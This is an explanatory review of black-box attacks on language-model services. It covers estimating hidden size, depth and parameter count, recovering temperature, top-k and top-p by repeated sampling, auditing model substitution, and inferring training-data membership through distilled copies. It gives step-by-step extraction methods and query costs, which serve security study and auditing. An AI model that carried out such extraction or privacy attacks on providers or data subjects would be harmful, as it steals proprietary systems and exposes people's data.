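In tests on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters, the attack's estimate of the hidden dimension was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. Mixture-of-experts models were easier, with an average error of 9%, while the worst estimates for ordinary models were off by 49% to 64%. For Llama-3.1-8B, even a million samples per prompt were too few, and the bend appeared somewhere between 1,655 and 3,077, below the true hidden dimension of 4,096.

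### Estimating depth from response times

Before a language model can write anything, it has to process the prompt. With a very long prompt and an answer of one token, this accounts for nearly all the waiting time. Each layer compares every token in the prompt with the others, so the work grows with the square of the prompt's length $\ell$. It also grows with the number of layers $L$ and the hidden dimension $d$:

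$$T \approx \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha$$

The attacker estimates the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by timing open models with known dimensions, then times the target at several prompt lengths and solves for the number of layers, $L$. If a reference model has 32 layers, and the target has the same hidden dimension $d$ but its response time rises 1.25 times as steeply with $\ell^2$, the target has about 40 layers. The timings give only the product of $L$ and $d$, so an estimate of $d$ that is 20% too low would give 50 layers instead of 40.

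The parameter count follows from a standard design. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, which Ellis and colleagues use when they know nothing better, and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the formula is roughly

$$P \approx 2Vd + 13Ld^2$$

For Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, this gives the correct figure of 8.0 billion parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, even with the true depth and dimension, it gives 3.2 billion, which is close to the 3.4 billion parameters the model uses for each token but only about a tenth of its total. An attacker who doesn't know that the target is a mixture-of-experts model could therefore underestimate its total size by a factor of about ten.

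For models with at least 3 billion parameters, estimates of depth and parameter count had an average error of about 53% when the attacker had an accurate hidden dimension. When Ellis and colleagues used NightVision's own estimates throughout, on models from 4 to 30 billion parameters, the average errors were about 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. The lower depth error probably reflects a different mix of models, since a less accurate hidden dimension should make depth estimates worse. Below 3 billion parameters, the errors often exceeded 100%.

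A commercial service would be harder to time. Ellis and colleagues sent one request at a time to models on single graphics processors, whereas a provider may spread a large model over many processors that also serve other customers. Calibrating on one type of processor and attacking on another still gave errors of only around 50%. But the Qwen 3.5 models needed a separate calibration, because many of their layers use a form of attention whose computation doesn't grow with the square of the prompt length. An outsider wouldn't know in advance which calibration a closed model needs.

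### Is NightVision practical?

The timing part takes only 10 million tokens. Finding the hidden dimension takes more than 200 billion for a model with billions of parameters, and the largest tests used about 800 billion. That would cost between $400,000 and $1.6 million at $2 per million tokens, the price of gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023, or between $2 million and $8 million at $10 per million. The actual bill could be lower, because about three quarters of the tokens come from a system prompt that is counted in full on every call, and some services charge less for repeated text.

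The number of calls is as much of an obstacle as the price. Taking a million samples for each of 20,000 prompts requires 20 billion calls, over 130 times the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba's copying campaign. At 10,000 calls a minute, they would take almost four years. A provider would also easily notice billions of requests made of random symbols.

When NightVision got within 30% of the true dimension, it needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the attack with a bias of −1. The largest hidden dimension tested was 4,096, and a wider target would need a larger common set. For now, a competitor with a million dollars would probably gain more by buying useful answers and training on them. More efficient prompts could change this, and Ellis and colleagues expect that better attacks exist.

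### Estimating size from obscure facts

An outsider who sees only a model's text output can estimate its size by testing it on obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) asked models 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, such as the year someone founded a particular museum or the specialism of a little-known computer scientist. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them in its weights. According to earlier research, models can store around 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and a founding year takes about 9 bits.

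Li calibrated the test on 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers $A$ rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters $N$:

$$A = 0.159\,\log_{10} N + \text{constant}$$

Li estimates a closed model's size by measuring its score $A$ and solving for the size $N$. Raising the score by five percentage points doubles the estimate. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% range extends a factor of about 3.2 above and below the estimate.

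Unlike NightVision's formula, the test responds to a model's total size. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the scores better than the parameters used per token. The calibration seems to hold for newer models, because models of a given size have hardly improved at recalling obscure facts since 2023. By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two points a month at a fixed size, so an old calibration based on that test would make new models look far too large.

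The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters and attracted a lot of attention. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two main problems. In that version, Li deducted points for wrong answers, but the code raised any negative tier score to zero, although the paper said it didn't. This mostly helped small models, which guess a lot and get hard questions wrong. It narrowed the gap between small and large models, so a high score from a closed model translated into an enormous size estimate. Sturb and LawrenceC also judged 131 of the questions to be ambiguous or to have wrong reference answers, often because several researchers or places shared a name.

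Fixing both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC don't trust that number either, and see the change as evidence that the method is unreliable for closed models. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper and code in about four days, and agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised paper no longer deducts points for wrong answers, leaves out 89 faulty questions and gives ranges for its estimates. The table shows the estimates in trillions of parameters.

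| Model | First version | Sturb and LawrenceC | Revised version (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 (1.5 to 15.1) |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 (0.6 to 6.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 (0.2 to 2.4) |

The ranges reflect how far open models scatter around the line, but not the choice of scoring rule, so the real uncertainty is greater. The calibration includes only two sizes of open model with a trillion or more parameters, about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 extends the line well beyond them. Li suggests using the results to rank models, but comparisons can change too. The first version estimated GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to be almost equal in size, while the revised one estimates GPT-5 to be nearly three times as large.

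Refusals are another problem, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15% and scored over 20 points higher overall. The revised test estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 has only 236 billion parameters, about a seventh of its estimate for Opus 4.6. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

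## How can temperature, top-k and top-p be recovered from generated text?

An outsider can work out a language model's decoding settings by sending one prompt thousands of times and counting how often each token comes back. Naseh and colleagues estimated temperatures this way to within about 0.02 on average, but only on systems they had configured themselves. The calculation also needs the model's probabilities from before the decoding rule changed them. Providers of the leading models now tend to withhold those probabilities and fix the settings for every customer, so the attack has fewer targets than in 2023. Similar statistics now help customers check which model a service really runs.

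### The decoding rules as formulas

Let $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ be the model's probabilities for the next token, starting with the likeliest, and let $p_1', p_2', \ldots$ be the probabilities with which the service outputs those tokens. Under greedy search, $p_1' = 1$. Beam search with a beam size of $b$ keeps the $b$ sequences with the highest values of

$$\prod_{s=1}^{t} p(w_s \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{s-1})$$

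at each step $t$, and outputs the best one at the end.

A temperature of $\tau$ divides the logits $z_i$, which is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling:

$$p_i' = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Top-k and top-p share one formula, in which $m$ is the number of tokens they keep:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j} \quad \text{for } i \le m, \qquad p_i' = 0 \quad \text{for } i > m$$

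Under top-k, $m$ equals $k$ for every prompt. Under top-p, $m$ is the smallest number of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so it changes from prompt to prompt. A service can combine temperature, top-k and top-p, and Naseh and colleagues applied them in that order in their set-ups.

Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10, and a service samples from it with a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.8. The temperature squares and rescales the probabilities, which gives 0.725, 0.181, 0.065 and 0.029. The first token's probability is below 0.8, but the first two add up to 0.906, so the service keeps only those two and outputs them with rescaled probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

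### Telling sampling, greedy search and beam search apart

The attack has six stages. In the first, the attacker repeats a prompt and checks whether the answers differ, which would mean the service samples. Identical long answers are strong evidence against sampling. Even if every token in a 50-token answer had a 99% chance of being chosen, the chance of getting that answer 20 times in a row would be only about 4 in 100,000.

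Short answers from current models are much less informative. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages and at a temperature of 1. In almost a third of the combinations of model, question and language, the model gave the same answer every time. Qwen3-Max always chose 42. Varying answers don't rule out a temperature of 0 either. That setting should make a model repeat itself, but about 10% of the combinations still gave varying answers within a single provider.

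If the answers don't vary, the second stage separates greedy search from beam search. The attacker requests a continuation of one token, then two, then three, always from the same starting text. Greedy search only adds tokens to the previous continuation, while beam search may change earlier tokens when a different sequence scores higher. In one example, a service using beam search continued "Students opened their" with "doors to the public". When the attacker requested one more token, the continuation became "doors for the first time".

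These changes also reveal the beam size. Beam search keeps only the $b$ most likely tokens at the first step, so if a token that ranks seventh in the model's list appears in that position, the beam size is at least seven. The attacker repeats this with other prompts and takes the largest rank number seen as the estimate. Naseh and colleagues identified the decoding type correctly for all 1,000 simulated services. They report high accuracy for beam sizes from 2 to 10 using 40 prompts, but give no figure.

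### Temperature from two tokens

For a service that samples, the third stage estimates the temperature by comparing the two likeliest tokens before and after decoding:

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = z_1 - z_2, \qquad \ln\frac{p_1'}{p_2'} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\tau}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives

$$\tau = \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{\ln(p_1'/p_2')}$$

Top-k and top-p don't affect this result, because they multiply both tokens' probabilities by the same factor, which cancels. In the four-token example, the attacker divides ln(0.5/0.25) by ln(0.8/0.2) and gets exactly 0.5. A result of 1 means that the service doesn't adjust the temperature.

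The attacker has to estimate $p_1'$ and $p_2'$ by counting, so the result contains sampling error. With $N$ samples, its standard error is roughly

$$\frac{\tau^2}{|\ln(p_1/p_2)|}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{p_1'} + \frac{1}{p_2'}\right)}$$

In the example, the standard error is about 0.03 with 1,000 samples and 0.01 with 10,000. Naseh and colleagues likewise found that 1,000 queries were too few and 10,000 were enough. The prompt matters as much as the number of queries. If the model's top two probabilities were 0.30 and 0.29 and only those two tokens survived truncation, the standard error with 10,000 samples would be about 0.15, because the attacker would be dividing one number close to zero by another.

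In nine tests on GPT-2 that combined temperature with top-k, top-p or both, the average temperature estimates were between 0.002 and 0.010 too high. For GPT-3, the estimates were 0.596, 0.701 and 0.795 for true temperatures of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The estimates for the open model GPT-Neo varied more, with a spread of 0.066 around a true value of 0.9.

### Counting tokens to find k

In the fourth stage, the attacker counts how many different tokens the service ever outputs after a given prompt. If the count stops at 40 for several unrelated prompts, the service almost certainly uses top-k with *k* = 40, because top-p would give a different count for each prompt. This stage doesn't require the model's probabilities.

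The attack is difficult because the attacker must wait for the rarest permitted token to appear. If that token has a probability of 0.0001, it takes 10,000 queries on average to see it once, and there is a 0.7% chance of missing it after 50,000. Flatter distributions make the rarest token more likely, so Naseh and colleagues recommend prompts that many tokens could plausibly follow. A temperature below 1 makes rare tokens rarer. The table gives the number of queries Naseh and colleagues used, which was not necessarily the minimum.

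| True *k* | Top-k alone | Top-k with a temperature of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 700 | 1,500 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 60 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| 80 | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 20,000 |

### Measuring what top-p keeps

If the counts differ between prompts, the fifth stage tests for top-p. The attacker applies the estimated temperature to the model's probabilities, then divides any surviving token's adjusted probability by its observed probability. The quotient is the total probability of the tokens the service kept, so a value of 1 means it discarded none.

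In the four-token example, the quotient is 0.725/0.8, or 0.906, although the true setting is 0.8. Any top-p above 0.725 and up to 0.906 would keep the same two tokens, so this prompt can't narrow the setting further. Top-k with *k* = 2 would also produce the same output.

A second prompt can settle both points. Suppose its next-token probabilities, after temperature is applied, are 0.40, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.07, and the service outputs four different tokens. This rules out *k* = 2. The first three probabilities add up to 0.77 and the first four to 0.85, so top-p must lie between those values.

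The quotient can never exceed the true *p* by more than the probability of the last token kept, so prompts with many plausible continuations give good estimates. On GPT-2, the attack estimated true values of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.90 as 0.750, 0.847 and 0.899, and 5,000 queries were enough. A slightly wrong *p* can still change the output distribution for prompts the attacker did not measure, although Naseh and colleagues argue that it is harmless because the distribution stays the same. Their argument holds for the measured prompt, but with 0.906 in place of 0.8, the second prompt above would keep five tokens instead of the real service's four.

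They also suggest a simpler estimate, the sum of the model's probabilities for all the tokens that appear. This sum depends less on the exact value of any one probability, but it may be less accurate when the attacker knows the probabilities well.

### Separating k and p when a service uses both

The sixth stage deals with a service that applies top-k and then top-p. The quotient is then the probability $S_k$ that top-k keeps, multiplied by the share of $S_k$ that top-p keeps. That share is always close to *p*, but $S_k$ depends on the prompt, so the attacker concludes that top-k came first if the quotient varies widely between prompts.

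To find *k*, the attacker compares the quotients $R_A$ and $R_B$ from two prompts. Treating the top-p share as equal in both, it cancels:

$$\frac{R_A}{R_B} \approx \frac{S_k^{A}}{S_k^{B}}$$

The attacker can compute the right-hand side for every candidate *k* from the model's probabilities and picks the *k* that fits. Dividing either quotient by its $S_k$ then gives an estimate of *p*. In six tests with *k* between 30 and 50, the attack underestimated *k* by 1 to 5 and overestimated *p* by 0.006 to 0.033. Naseh and colleagues doubt that this combination matters much in practice.

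### The cost, and a defence

The attack takes the most queries when a service uses both top-k and top-p, because the attacker has to go through all the sampling stages. Naseh and colleagues estimate that this takes about 400,000 queries of five tokens each. At OpenAI's prices at the time, those 2 million tokens cost $0.80, $1, $4 or $40, depending on which of four GPT-3 models the service used. By comparison, they calculate that choosing the settings through human evaluation instead of stealing them would cost $63,000, if 20 people each judged 100 paragraphs for each of nine candidate settings at $3.50 per paragraph.

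In a final trial with 100 randomly configured services, the attack identified every combination of rules correctly. To check the estimated values, Naseh and colleagues compared output distributions using KL divergence. Two samples from identical settings typically differed by about 0.002, while samples from different settings usually differed by more than 0.1. Most of their reconstructions scored below 0.01.

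One proposed defence is for the service to replace 10% of its tokens with random picks from among the most likely ones. This raised all the estimates. Temperatures of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 were estimated as 0.79, 0.92 and 1.07, and top-p values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 as 0.79, 0.90 and 0.99. On 150 story prompts, the text's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it, rose by 0.2% to 9%.

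An attacker who knows about the replacements could probably correct for them. Suppose the service in the four-token example draws its replacements evenly from all four tokens. The observed probabilities become 0.745, 0.205, 0.025 and 0.025, and the formula returns a temperature of 0.54. Subtracting 0.025 from each and dividing by 0.9 restores 0.8 and 0.2. Naseh and colleagues didn't test this correction.

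The defence also suits stories much better than code. If every replacement differed from the original token, only about 1 in 200 programs of 50 tokens would be unchanged.

### Using prompts with many equally likely answers

Finding *k* takes many queries mostly because some of the top *k* tokens rarely appear. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of queries in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* by looking for prompts whose possible answers are about equally likely. If a service chooses evenly among *k* tokens, $2k \ln k$ queries reveal all of them with probability at least $1 - 1/k$. For *k* = 100, that is about 920 queries, compared with the 8,000 in the table above.

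Such prompts were hard to write. When a list of random digits ended in "2 4 6", the models strongly favoured 8. Ippolito and colleagues settled on two lists for the model to continue, one of 16 random nouns and one of 16 random adverbs. They sampled in batches of 100 until both prompts gave the same number of different words and the rarest word had appeared at least twice, up to a limit of 3,200 samples per prompt.

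They tested this on 100 services per model, with *k* anywhere from 1 to 500.

| Model | Within 5 of the true *k* | Exactly right | Reported average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.7B | 81% | 22% | 1.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 80% | 44% | 0.9 |
| GPT-2 | 76% | 28% | 1.3 |
| BLOOM-3B | 71% | 0% | 2.3 |

The reported average errors look too small, perhaps because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. For GPT-2 XL, 20% of the estimates were off by six or more, so the average distance from the true value must be at least 1.2. The method worked best for *k* below 300, which covers most real uses.

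To estimate top-p, Ippolito and colleagues used prompts with a short list of natural endings, such as "The accident occurred on March". They counted the number of different dates generated, *n*, and added up the *n* largest probabilities from a reference model. They then averaged this sum with the one from a similar prompt about months.

They also tried four prompts on ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23. The estimates of *p* were 0.74, 0.79, 0.84 and 0.86, averaging 0.81. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this figure. One prompt asked ChatGPT to roll a 20-sided die, and only 14 of the 20 numbers came up. Top-p could explain the six missing numbers, but so could a model that rarely chooses them even without top-p, as Bruckner's results suggest many models do.

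Neither team tested a model built for code. Ippolito and colleagues chose words likely to be single tokens in any model trained on web text, and they note that code models may need different prompts. Much of a program is also nearly determined by the code before it, so an attacker would have to find places where many tokens are plausible, such as the name of a new variable.

### How much depends on the model's own probabilities?

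Estimates of temperature and top-p are only as accurate as the reference probabilities used to calculate them. In the four-token example, suppose the attacker's reference model gives the top two tokens probabilities of 0.45 and 0.30 instead of the true 0.50 and 0.25. The estimated temperature is then 0.29 instead of 0.50, and extra queries only make the attacker more confident in the wrong value.

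Ippolito and colleagues measured this effect for top-p using two reference models. The table shows how often the estimate was within 0.05 of the true value.

| Target | Reference: GPT-2 | Reference: GPT-3 Davinci |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 93% | 8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 7% |
| BLOOM-3B | 77% | 7% |
| Pythia-2.7B | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 23% | 51% |

The true values ranged from 0 to 1, so an attacker who always guessed 0.5 would be within 0.05 about 10% of the time. The attack on the other four models did no better than such guessing when GPT-3 Davinci was the reference. GPT-2 was a good stand-in for several models of its generation, but there is little reason to expect it to resemble current models.

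Naseh and colleagues tested a milder mismatch, in which a service adds a hidden prompt to an otherwise unmodified model. The attacker sent a long story about a girl with magical powers, and the service put an instruction to complete such a story before it. As a reference, the attacker used the same model without the instruction. Because the two inputs shared so much text, the hidden instruction hardly changed the next token's probabilities. Temperature estimates were off by about 0.01 and top-p estimates by up to 0.025. However, the instruction closely matched the story, and a long system prompt for a coding assistant might have a larger effect.

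Fine-tuning is harder to work around, because it changes the model itself. Unless the attacker has already stolen a good substitute, only the parts of the attack that don't need probabilities still work. With these, the attacker can distinguish sampling from greedy and beam search, and can find *k* if top-k is applied last.

When an API withholds log probabilities, an attacker may still be able to estimate them by sampling. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) uses this approach to test whether a particular model wrote a text. With 1,000 samples, the tests usually did almost as well as with exact probabilities. To steal decoding settings, the attacker would have to sample the underlying model directly at a temperature of 1 with no truncation, as Ippolito and colleagues did for GPT-3. Sampling only the target service would give the probabilities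 after the decoding settings are applied, which the attacker already has. In the four-token example, estimating the probabilities before and after decoding from 10,000 samples each would double the standard error of the temperature to about 0.02.

An older approach, described by Ippolito and colleagues, does not use probabilities. In 2020, Tay and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the decoding settings from a passage of generated text. This method needs training examples made with known settings, but not repeated answers to one prompt, so it might work better on services that store old answers or switch between models.

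### Reasoning models and fixed settings

Customers can no longer choose decoding settings on many of the strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top-p and log probabilities from any request that uses reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can answer without it. Claude Fable 5.2 also always reasons, and requests to it should omit temperature, top-p and top-k, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. OpenRouter, which resells many companies' models, lists the removal of these settings among the changes in Claude Opus 4.7. Moonshot AI fixes temperature and top-p for Kimi K2.6 and publishes the top-p value, 0.95.

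A company that builds a writing tool on one of these models has no decoding settings of its own to hide. The attack still applies to companies that run an open model themselves or use a hosted one with reasoning switched off. If the model is open and unmodified, the attacker can download it and compute the exact probabilities.

The provider's own fixed settings remain secret in some cases, but reasoning makes them hard to measure. The model writes a different reasoning text $r$ each time before it gives its answer $a$, so the probability that an outsider observes is an average over all of those texts:

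$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(a \mid r)$$

Suppose a model reasons its way to "heads" in 60% of runs and "tails" in 40%, then states its conclusion with near certainty. The 60:40 split comes from choices made throughout the reasoning, so the attacker has no single pair of model probabilities to compare it with. On similar grounds, Bruckner excluded models that always reason. He also excluded some chat services that used 40 to 60 tokens for each one-word answer without showing any reasoning.

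Hidden tokens also raise the price. At Claude Fable 5.2's rate of $40 per million output tokens, 400,000 answers of 50 tokens each would cost $800. Anthropic also rejects prefills, in which the customer writes the start of the model's answer, so an attacker can't make the model continue from mid-sentence and sample only the next word.

The way a service handles requests could also mislead an attacker. Ippolito and colleagues point out that a service that saves and resends its answers would appear to use greedy search. A service that divided requests among ten different models, each using greedy search, could look like it was using top-k with *k* = 10.

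Bruckner checked for stored answers by looking for questions that always got the same answer and also got it unusually fast. Of 2,040 cases with a single answer, only 14 were fast for their model, and none was fast enough to suggest a stored answer. Providers do often save their processing of a repeated prompt, which makes the request cheaper without changing the probabilities. This happened in 13% of his requests.

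### Checking which model an API runs

A reseller can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model, so its customers may want to know whether they are getting the advertised one. Bruckner cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that didn't match those of the original weights.

The same kind of counts used to recover decoding settings can also identify a model. An auditor collects one-word answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the suspect service, then compares the two distributions using a distance that runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The median distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.46 between different models.

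The full test of 40 combinations of question and language had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning it would wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and accept 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 queries, the rate was 10.6%. Writer's flagship model, Palmyra X5, was as close to an open Qwen model as two samples of the same model usually are. Bruckner presents this as a statistical match, not an accusation.

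*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests a similar idea on 240 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute, using 250 requests per audit. The test distinguished the substitutes from genuine models, even within the Claude and DeepSeek families. In these trials, though, the substitute answered every request.

A provider that recognises the test questions could send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore proposes a test that can use ordinary prompts. The auditor gets one answer per prompt from the service and ranks it among many answers from a reference copy of the genuine model. If the models are the same, the service's answers should be spread evenly across the ranks.

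Unknown decoding settings are a problem for all such tests, because an honest provider with an unusual temperature can look like one that has switched models. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by estimating the temperature first. Their method is for models with public weights:

1. Send about 200 different prompts and collect one answer to each.
2. Run the answers through the claimed model, and measure how much more surprising each one is than an answer the model would typically write at a given temperature.
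3. Choose the temperature at which the surprise averages out to zero over the whole batch.
4. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
5. Raise the alarm if there are more of them than the genuine model produces under any of 16 to 19 plausible configurations.

For an answer with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_L$, the score in the second step is

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

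where $s_t = -\log q_{t,T}(y_t)$ is the surprise of token $t$ at temperature $T$, $H_t$ is its expected value and $\sigma_t^2$ its variance. Changing the temperature shifts the scores of the whole batch, whereas a substitute model adds individual answers that remain surprising at any temperature.

The third step also recovers temperature efficiently. When Mei and colleagues requested a temperature of 0.5 from honest services, the fitted value averaged 0.498. Every token in every answer contributes to the estimate, so they needed only 200 requests for answers of up to 30 tokens, whereas Naseh and colleagues repeated one prompt 10,000 times. The fitted value can differ from the actual setting because top-p and other rules also shift it.

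On 26 honest services for two open models, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%, and each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The audit did worst when the substitute was the previous version of the claimed model, and in one of those settings it almost never detected the substitute, even with 400 requests.

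The range of configurations in the last step was essential because some providers apply penalties that discourage a model from repeating words. When Mei and colleagues left these penalties out of the calibration for short answers, the false alarm rate for the developer's own service rose to 27%. With penalties included, one service that openly adds its own system prompt still failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. Six of the 36 services they checked ignored the temperature in the request.

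Closed models that always reason are harder to audit, because nobody outside the company can run the weights and Bruckner's one-word test doesn't cover them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes using the reasoning summaries that some services show customers.

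## Does copying a model also reveal its training data?

Copying a model can reveal some of its training data, because the copy is trained on the target's answers, which depend on that data. The copy can't contain more information about the data than those answers did, but an attacker can query it without limit and inspect its internals. Even without a copy, a target may leak private data by repeating training records in its ordinary answers, and customers expose their own data to the provider with every query.

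### What the target's own answers reveal

Some language models have memorised long passages of text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that most models had not memorised most books, but that an entire Harry Potter novel could be extracted almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B.

Membership inference only tests whether a record the attacker already has was in the training data. It works because models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on. This can still be harmful. As De Cristofaro points out, finding someone's record in the training data of a medical model reveals something about their health. Regulators could use the same test to check whether a company had trained on personal data without a legal basis.

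For large language models, the test works poorly on single records. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, cite research in which it did no better than guessing when the training texts and the comparison texts came from the same source. Whole data sets are easier to detect. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one group of local models on the data set, kept a second group that had never seen it, and checked which group's answers the suspect model's answers resembled more. The method classified nearly all the suspect models correctly from their text output alone, but it became unreliable when a developer had used less than half of the data set.

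### A substitute as a stand-in for the target

An attacker who runs a substitute on their own computer can see its exact probabilities, which an API may withhold, and the internal vectors it computes them from. Attackers can use these vectors for attribute inference, which means guessing something sensitive about a record, such as the age of a text's author.

Chen, He and colleagues (2021), in *Killing One Bird with Two Stones*, tried this on services built on BERT. They sent each service news articles or reviews from other sources, matching the number of examples it was trained on, and fine-tuned their own BERT on the answers. The copies were between 90% and almost 100% as accurate as the services. They then ran texts with known attributes through each copy and trained a small network to predict those attributes from the copy's internal vectors. They applied this network to the service's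 training texts.

| Texts | What the attacker guesses | Always giving the commoner answer | Using plain BERT | Using the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | which of five people the text mentions (F1 score) | 50 | 31 | 84 |
| Blog posts | author's age group and gender | 50% | 56% | 66% |
| Customer reviews | author's age group and gender | 62% | 51% | 64% |

The F1 score combines the share of mentions the attacker finds with the share of guesses that are right. The copy helped a lot with news but very little with reviews. When the reviews service used XLNet, a different language model, the attack's accuracy fell to 62%, no better than always giving the more common answer.

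Even the news result is weak evidence of a leak from the training data. De Cristofaro suggests asking what a model reveals about people in its training data beyond what it reveals about anyone else. Chen and colleagues tested their attack only on the service's training texts, so they can't answer that question. They also didn't compare the copy with a BERT model trained to sort news by topic without the service's answers. Such a model might have worked as well.

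Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, tested membership inference more rigorously. They trained targets on one set of records and distilled them using a separate set, so the substitutes never saw the targets' training data. The data were photographs, Wikipedia text, shopping records and hospital records. To judge whether a record $x$ with correct class $y$ was in the target's training data, the attacker proceeds as follows:

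1. Train about 100 imitation targets on similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. Distil each one with the queries used to copy the real target.
3. Record the logit that each resulting model gives the correct class, and fit one bell curve to the models descended from targets with the record and another to the rest.
4. Compare how well the two curves explain the logit $f(x)_y$ from the real substitute:

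$$\Lambda = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(f(x)_y)}{p_{\text{out}}(f(x)_y)}$$

Suppose the logits average 6 with the record and 4 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the real substitute gives a logit of 5.5, the ratio is about 2.7 in favour of membership. A model thief can easily carry out the second step because they chose the queries, but they need data like the target's for the first step.

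Distillation lowered the attack's average accuracy but left many records almost as exposed as before. Compared with attacking the target directly, accuracy for 5% of records fell by less than 8 percentage points on photographs, 5 on shopping records and 4 on hospital records. Some of these records may have been hard to detect in the first place.

In one case, an attacker guessed whether a photograph of a red parrot was in the training data from the target's predictions for ten other images alone, and was right 73% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. Only two of the ten images showed birds. Most of the others had similar red colours, and a target trained on the parrot photograph gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds. This explains how a substitute can carry traces of training records that nobody sent to the target as queries.

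The attack on the substitute also worked better than an attack on the stored answers alone. Training the substitute can't add information about the target's data, but it seems to make the existing traces easier to detect.

These models were small. The image networks took less than 15 seconds each to train, whereas training 100 imitations of a commercial language model is beyond almost any attacker. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, tested larger models, using teachers with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and 5,500 private training examples. They trained students to imitate these teachers on 5,500 other examples, using six distillation methods. The strongest attack on each method rated a randomly chosen private example as more likely to be training data than an unseen one 64% to 83% of the time, depending on the method. The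 students also reproduced 11.35% of the samples that their teachers had memorised.

### What code models memorise

Public code contains passwords, email addresses and other people's licensed work, so the same questions matter for code models. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested the open model StarCoder2-15B on 1,000 passages of Java from its training data. Given 250 tokens, it reproduced the next 50 exactly in 54.9% of cases. After fine-tuning on 20,000 other Java files, it did so in 23.5%. Every passage occurred more than three times in the training data, so these rates are weak evidence about files that occur once.

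The table shows how the rate varied with the type of content when the model received only 100 tokens.

| Content | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries and other stored data | 81% | 29% |
| Licence notices | 76% | 12% |
| Program logic | 35% | 16% |
| Documentation | 30% | 9% |

Salerno and colleagues also found many names, email addresses and GitHub links in the output, but they don't give a rate for them.

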